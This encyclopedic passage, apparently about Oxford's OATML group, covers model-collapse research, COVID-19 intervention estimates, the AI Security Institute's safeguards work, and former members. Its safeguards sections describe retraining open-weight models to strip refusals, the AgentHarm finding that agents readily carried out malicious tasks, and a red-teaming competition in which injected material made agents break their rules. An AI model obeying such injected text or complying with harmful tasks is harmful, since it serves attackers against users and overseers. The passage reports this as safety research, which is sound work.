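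When no real data was kept, performance got worse. The *Nature* paper describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These figures are probably the size of the rise. They cannot be the starting and final values, because the first model's perplexity was already 34. The vertical axis of the preprint's plot runs from 35 to 60, which fits this reading. *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a perplexity of 53 for the ninth generation, which also fits.

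In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the ninth generation's perplexity was only 37. The models in this version trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

A perplexity of 53 is still far better than the untuned model's 115, but the text had clearly deteriorated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a very high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Penalising repeated phrases doubled the perplexity.

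The prompts always came from the real text, which kept each generation tied to human writing and probably made the loss smaller. But the models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, and this probably made the loss larger. Beam search removes rare wording systematically, whereas in the theory rare items disappear by chance. The experiment therefore shows that a loop of this kind does damage, but it is not a clean test of the theory.

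### Replacing old data or keeping them

Old web pages remain available when developers train new models, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two training regimes. In the "replace" regime, each generation of models trains only on the newest generated data, while in the "accumulate" regime it trains on the original data and everything generated since.

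They worked out the difference for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each generation adds T data points with noise of variance σ². After n generations, the test error, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is

replace: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulate: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ σ²d / (T − d − 1) × π²/6

The first formula comes from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. Under replace, each generation keeps all the earlier noise and adds as much new noise as the first did. Under accumulate, the i-th batch makes up 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fitted weights by 1/i as much as under replace and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. By the tenth generation, the error is 10 times that of the first under replace and 1.55 times under accumulate. Under accumulate, it never exceeds 1.65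 times the first generation's error.

Accumulating data also means training on more of it, which might have explained the result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third regime, in which all the data come from the latest model but the dataset grows as fast as it does when data accumulate. The error then grows with the logarithm of n, slowly but without limit. Xu and colleagues found that training only on the latest model's output can work if the datasets grow faster than that, and that they must grow faster still if the estimates are biased.

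Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment were machine-made. Test loss rose over the generations under replace, and stayed level or fell under accumulate. Under replace, it rose faster at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model favor more likely words. That fits the suspicion that beam search contributed to the damage in the OPT-125m experiment.

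The results for images were less reassuring. For a model that generated human faces, the error still rose under accumulate, though much more slowly than under replace. The faces continued to vary in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. This looks like early collapse, even though the original photographs stayed in the training set.

Shumailov and colleagues had tried a similar simulation in the 2023 preprint, fitting a bell curve to all the data so far. They concluded that the changes were weaker but still inevitable. The two groups disagree more about whether to call this collapse than about what happens when data accumulate.

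### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much of the dispute comes from this question. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern the error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: vanishing variance, groups that merge or disappear, lost rare cases, and invented cases that the real data would never contain. The eighth is a change in how fast performance improves with more data. Rylan Schaeffer also co-led the work on accumulating data.

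In one example, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who trained it counted this as collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted the same result as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about OPT-125m. They read the preprint's plot as showing that perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They conclude that the experiment shows collapse only in the sense of invented cases. That seems too strict, because a growing share of text to which the first model assigned very high probability is what one would expect if rare cases were being lost.

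They also calculated that, in the simple model that copies frequencies, the expected number of generations until total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy of the original distribution. Public text contains about a quadrillion tokens, so humanity could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse begin.

This answers fears of late collapse well, but it does not apply to early collapse. Suresh and colleagues showed that the time a model takes to forget a word depends on how many times the word occurs, so a word that occurs ten times is at risk even in an enormous corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose some rare cases and say that nobody knows how many or how quickly. They expect this to harm smaller groups of people disproportionately, a concern that Shumailov and colleagues had also raised.

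Xu and colleagues object to judging collapse by average error, because a developer trains one line of models, not thousands, so the typical run matters more than the average. In their simulation, a few runs in which the variance exploded dominated the average error, while most runs lost nearly all their variety. The simulation used the replace regime, so it does not show that the same would happen if developers kept their old data.

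Other researchers believe that even a small amount of generated data does harm. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Dohmatob and colleagues as saying that collapse generally persists unless the generated share of the training data shrinks to zero. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that a small proportion can cause collapse and that larger models tend to amplify the effect.

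### Mixing in new real data

The web also gains new human writing, usually unlabelled and mixed with generated text. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case for a bell curve in any number of dimensions. In each round, some of the new points come from the current model and the rest from the true distribution. Training uses all the data collected so far and treats every point alike.

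They proved that the estimates converge to the truth if and only if a certain sum grows without limit. Each round adds to this sum the new batch's share of real data multiplied by the batch's weight in the whole pool. With batches of equal size, the weight of batch t is roughly 1/t, and the sum of 1/t has no limit, so any fixed share of real data is enough, even 1%. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/ln t works, but 1/√t shrinks too fast.

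Generated data can slow convergence. Suppose the current estimate of the mean is off by δ. Real points are right on average, but generated points repeat the error, so if a share α of the new points is generated, the new points are off by αδ on average. Adding one of them to a pool of N points reduces the error by a fraction of about (1 − α)/N. As the pool grows, this part of the squared error falls in proportion to N^(−2(1−α)). Random scatter adds a part that falls as 1/N. The part that falls more slowly dominates, which is the scatter when less than half of each batch is generated and the repeated error when more than half is.

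| Generated share of each batch | Squared error falls as | Data needed to halve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50% | 1/N | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 1/N^0.5 | 4 times as much |
| 90% | 1/N^0.2 | 32 times as much |
| 99% | 1/N^0.02 | about 10¹⁵ times as much |

So a model trained on 99% generated data avoids collapse in theory but learns almost nothing more in practice. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, its squared error rose by 62% before falling. They also calculated the value of a perfect detector of generated data, though reliable detection remains an unsolved problem. With a million points, 90% to 95% of them generated, discarding the generated ones would make the estimate of the mean as accurate as having about 1,000 times as many real points.

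The theorem and the finding that any lasting share of generated data does harm can both be true. If the generated data come from a model with a fixed flaw, a fixed share of that flaw remains in the pool, however large the pool grows. In Turgeman and Tirer's set-up, the generator is refitted each round, so the errors in the generator and the pool shrink together.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to real models. A bell curve is fully described by its mean and covariance, so it cannot represent the loss of rare words. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The generator improved on its starting quality whenever the mix included new real images, and only then. But when the share of generated images was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theorem does not predict.

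### Several models, and data generated on purpose

On the web, many models learn from each other's output. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeated the OPT-125m experiment with the training text divided among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the model. After each round, they pooled the output and divided it up again. A single model did best over the first few rounds, but over ten rounds the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. Hodel and West suggest that models with different training data can correct each other's errors. Using a larger model made the collapse worse when there were only one or two models.

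*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) maps which models learn from which and proves a condition for collapse. A model avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced back to a stable source, such as real data. A model with one such source can still collapse if it also learns from another model that has none.

It is uncertain how close the web is to the 50% mark. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer and colleagues put this at a thousandth of all the words humanity produces. The figure is old, and it counts all the words generated, whether or not they were published. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that generated material has reached web pages, benchmark datasets and even the labels that developers pay people to write.

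Developers also generate training data on purpose. The DeepLearning.AI article mentions Alpaca, a model that surpassed the original LLaMA after fine-tuning on 52,000 examples written by GPT-3.5. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for language models that its subtitle calls "fully synthetic". Shumailov and colleagues had already narrowed their claim between the two versions of their paper. They attributed irreversible defects to the "use" of generated content in the 2023 abstract and to its "indiscriminate use" in the 2024 abstract.

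A developer who deliberately generates training data can use a stronger model to produce the data, check the results and discard the bad ones. The theorems on replacing and accumulating data don't include this selection, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave human filtering, among other questions, for later work.

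## Work for governments, research on safeguards, and former members

In 2020, several members of OATML turned from neural networks to estimating how much each government restriction slowed the spread of COVID-19. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020), published in *Science*, estimated the effects of seven measures in 41 countries between January and May 2020. Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, then doctoral students in the group, led the study with Mrinank Sharma of Oxford's statistics department, and Gal was a co-author. The lead authors and the senior author were also employees or affiliates of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the forum post *FHI paper published in Science*.

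### How the COVID-19 model worked

Most governments imposed several restrictions within days of each other, so no single country's data could separate their effects. But countries chose different measures and introduced them in different orders. On average, a pair of measures had 504 days, added up over all countries, on which only one was in force.

The model concerns the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Each country starts with its own value, R₀, and each measure multiplies it by a fixed factor:

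R = R₀ × e^(−α₁x₁) × e^(−α₂x₂) × …

Here x is 1 on days when a measure is in force and 0 otherwise, and α is the strength of its effect. An α of 0.48, for example, cuts R by 38%. Because the factors multiply, each measure removes a share of the transmission that remains after the others.

Nobody can observe R directly, so the model estimates the daily growth in infections from confirmed cases, which lag infections by about 11 days on average, and from deaths, which lag them by about 22. That growth implies a value of R, given that about five days pass between one infection and the next. If the gap were always exactly five days, growth of 15% a day would mean that R was 2.

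These delays are uncertain, so the model puts a probability distribution over their averages, much as a Bayesian neural network does for its weights. It also lets the effect of each measure vary between countries and adds random noise to the daily growth rate to account for changes that the measures don't explain. A sampling algorithm then draws values of α from the posterior.

Banholzer, van Weenen and colleagues (2021) later analysed the same data with a similar model of their own in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*. The table gives both sets of estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

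| Measure | Reduction found by Brauner and colleagues | Reduction found by Banholzer and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% (17 to 60) | 32% (17 to 47) |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% (16 to 54) | 23% (12 to 34) |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% (−3 to 49) | 18% (5 to 30) |
| Only high-risk businesses closed | 18% (−8 to 40) | 5% (−5 to 17) |
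| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% (−5 to 31) | 12% (5 to 18) |

The intervals in the first column are wider partly because they include differences between countries, which Banholzer and colleagues did not model.

The low figure for stay-at-home orders, 13%, surprised people who had read that lockdowns worked very well. Countries that issued such an order nearly always had all the other measures in place, so 13% is the effect the order added to theirs. Earlier studies found a large effect because they counted several measures together as "lockdown".

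An epidemic shrinks once R is below 1. The average R₀ was 3.3, so closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people would reduce R to about 0.97 (3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58). On these estimates, some countries could have just barely shrunk their epidemics without ordering people to stay at home.

### Testing the estimates

Brauner and colleagues re-ran the analysis under 206 alternative conditions, such as leaving out a country, using only data on deaths, or changing the assumed delays. They classed a reduction in R of more than 35% as a large effect and one of less than 17.5% as a small effect. Limiting gatherings to ten people had a large effect in 99% of the conditions, and closing schools and universities had one in 96%. Stay-at-home orders had a small effect in 96%.

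These percentages are shares of the tests that the team chose to run, so 96% is not the probability that the estimate is right. Of the 206 conditions, 125 come from varying the same three average delays in combination, and only 14 concern influences that the model leaves out. Banholzer and colleagues' estimate of 23% for schools and universities would not count as large. Their ranking of the measures was similar, however, so the order of the measures seems more trustworthy than the sizes of their effects. They also found that the choice of countries and the definitions of the measures mattered more than the details of the model.

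The team tested the model's structure separately in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020), which compared eight models. In one, each measure removed a fixed share of the original transmission instead of a share of what remained. Others had no noise in transmission. Since nobody knows the true effects, the team judged the models partly by how well they predicted the epidemic in six countries left out of the fitting. Models with transmission noise predicted better and gave steadier estimates.

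The noise term can absorb changes in transmission that occur because people become more careful at times unrelated to government action. But if people become more careful just as the government acts, the restriction's estimated effect includes the whole fall in transmission. Brauner and colleagues acknowledged that their checks could not rule this out.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in the 500 US counties with the most infections, in *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19*. In Google's mobility data, time spent at home rose and fell together across counties, even after allowing for local rules. Rules alone explained 22% of the variation in time at home, while rules and the date together explained 66%.

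They then ran Brauner and colleagues' model on these counties, and it estimated that school closures cut R by 67%. They also used difference-in-differences, which compares places where a rule changed with places where it did not over the same days, so that changes common to both cancel out. By this method, school closures had no statistically significant effect. Stay-at-home orders had the clearest effect, 7% or 17% depending on the version used.

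The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original study. Liu and colleagues suspect that the order in which the measures were introduced distorted the 67% figure, which is far above the 38% in *Science*. Their data also run through the summer reopening, whereas Brauner and colleagues stopped each country's data when it first lifted a measure, because reopening a school with smaller classes does not simply reverse its closure. Difference-in-differences can also underestimate effects. If closures in one state make people elsewhere more cautious, the method subtracts part of the real effect. Still, the central criticism holds, because the *Science* estimates probably include some effect of voluntary caution as well as the rules. They are best read as on the high side.

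The team itself produced the strongest evidence against reusing the numbers. In *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) studied the second wave in 114 regions of seven European countries. They estimated that closing all schools and universities in that wave reduced R by only 7% (interval 4% to 10%). They think this was mainly because schools had adopted testing, ventilation and distancing, so closing one prevented fewer infections. Early closures may also have alarmed people into being careful, an effect that would have faded by the autumn.

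This is an example of distribution shift that could mislead a government. An estimate held up in almost all of 206 tests, but the tests all used data from the spring, so they could not reveal that it would be wrong by a factor of about five in the autumn. The second-wave estimates predicted transmission in the third wave better than the older ones did.

In September 2021, OATML reported that Brauner and Mindermann had presented their pandemic research on mask-wearing to the UK Cabinet Office and advised it on mask policy. This research was separate from the *Science* study, which had not estimated the effect of masks.

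### Gal's government role and the Safeguards team

In September 2023, Gal became the first research director of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new UK government body for studying the risks of the most capable AI models. Hogarth (2023), the Taskforce's chair, announced the appointment in its first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, and said that Gal would keep the Oxford post. Gal founded the Safeguards team there. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using an AI system for harm, such as trained refusals, filters, and the removal of dangerous material from training data.

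The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) later in 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In 2024 AISI named Gal as one of its three research directors, with Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield. AISI's staff page still listed Gal under that title in May 2026, but its list of leaders in June included only Irving and Summerfield of the three. By July, Gal's University of Oxford page listed his AISI role as "Expert Advisor". His role may have changed earlier than these pages suggest, as organisations often leave staff pages out of date.

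The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before and after their release. A red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses before others do, now carries out most of AISI's work on safeguards. According to a recruitment notice, the *Misuse Red Team* tests the protections on new models and reports the results to officials and to the models' developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The team also publishes research on how safeguards fail, which developers can use to repair them.

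Xander Davies, who leads this work with Eric Winsor, is also one of Gal's doctoral students at Oxford, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. The arrangement gives a student access to unreleased models that a university could hardly obtain, and gives AISI a route into academic research. Many of Gal's papers on safeguards are therefore joint work, and it would be wrong to credit them to OATML alone.

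### Removing dangerous knowledge

Safeguards are hardest to maintain on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and block it, but a user who downloads the weights can retrain the model to undo its refusals. Gal called protecting such models "a remaining massive challenge" in *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by his college, Christ Church.

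In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Gal was a senior author on the paper, a collaboration between Oxford, AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. Ordinary safety training leaves the knowledge in the weights and teaches the model not to use it. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it from scratch, which takes more data and computation.

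Filtering has to be fast because pretraining data run to hundreds of billions of tokens. The pipeline first searches for listed technical terms to find documents that might bear on biological threats. A slower trained classifier then examines only those documents, a minority of the total, to determine which to remove. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered, and compared them on questions that serve as proxies for knowledge useful to an attacker. Using proxies avoids testing for the dangerous knowledge itself, but a low score is only indirect evidence that a model would be useless to someone planning harm.

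Filtering sharply reduced this proxy knowledge without measurable damage to unrelated abilities. Earlier methods, applied after pretraining, had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, while the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This is a large improvement, but the researchers tested no further, and a determined group with more data could retrain them further.

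Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found through a search tool. A model that can read and reason about biology can use a document it has never seen before. This limitation matters more as developers connect models to the web. The experiments also don't show how well filtering would work for much larger models, which may be better at reconstructing the removed information from the remaining data.

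A developer who already has a trained model might prefer to delete the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call machine unlearning. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), including Gal and Mindermann, argue that this cannot be a complete safeguard. Researchers developed unlearning mainly for privacy, where the target is fairly clear, such as one person's records. Knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer security offers no such clear target, because the same facts help both defenders and attackers. Deleting enough to stop an attacker could also remove knowledge that a doctor or security engineer needs.

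Their other argument is that a model may combine individually harmless pieces of information into a harmful answer, so a developer could delete every dangerous document and still leave the model with the dangerous capability. Preventing this would require deleting the harmless pieces as well, which would do more damage to legitimate uses.

Both arguments apply to filtering too. *Deep Ignorance* addresses a narrower worry, that tampering can easily restore what a developer has suppressed. It does not show where to draw the line between dangerous and useful biology, and its finding that capabilities stayed intact concerns unrelated subjects, not neighbouring ones. Filtering seems worth doing for open-weight models when the dangerous material is specialised and few users need it. It would be much harder to justify for computer security, where much of what an attacker uses is ordinary programming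 knowledge.

### Measuring harmful behaviour by agents

Refusal tests were designed for chatbots, where the harm lies in what the model writes. An agent can use tools to carry out a task in several steps, so its refusals and its competence both matter more. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), which Gal co-authored with AISI researchers including Davies, is a benchmark that tests both. It has 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variations in wording, in 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment.

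The benchmark records whether the agent refuses and, if it does not, how much of the task it completes. The tools are simulated, so any fraudulent message the agent sends reaches nobody. Scoring completion separately matters because an attack that gets past a model's refusals can also make it less capable, and the refusal rate alone would then make the agent look more dangerous than it is.

Leading models in 2024 were surprisingly compliant with requests to carry out malicious tasks, even when nobody had tried to bypass their safeguards. When someone did try, the models often remained capable enough to complete the tasks. Training a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation evidently did not make it refuse reliably when it was carrying out tasks.

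*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), again co-authored by Gal and AISI staff, describes a much larger public competition. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break the rules set for them, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The success rate was only about 3%, but attackers can easily retry, and nearly every agent broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 tries. More capable models were not reliably more robust. The scores cannot be compared with those from AgentHarm, where the user openly asks for something harmful, because many of the competition's attacks came from material the agent encountered while working for someone else. They do suggest that agents remained vulnerable after a year of progress in capability.

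### Where members went

Several people moved from the group to Google DeepMind, including Zac Kenton and Clare Lyle. OATML's *Group Members* lists Kenton as a postdoc from 2018 to 2019 and Lyle as a doctoral student from 2018 to 2023. Sebastian Farquhar, who worked on semantic entropy, and Ilia Shumailov, first author of the model collapse paper, also moved to DeepMind, but OATML still listed them as associate members in October 2025.

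Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, in 2019, during a doctorate that ended in 2023. Before OATML existed, Gomez co-authored the 2017 paper at Google that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Mindermann, who finished in 2023, became the scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report. The report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in 2025, reviews the evidence on AI risks. Brauner, who stayed until 2024, also turned towards AI risk, and in 2023 published an article in *TIME* on what extinction risk has in common with the harms AI already causes.

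Tim Rudner wrote a series of introductions to AI safety for non-specialists while at Oxford. He joined New York University as an assistant professor and faculty fellow in 2022 and later took a faculty post at the University of Toronto.
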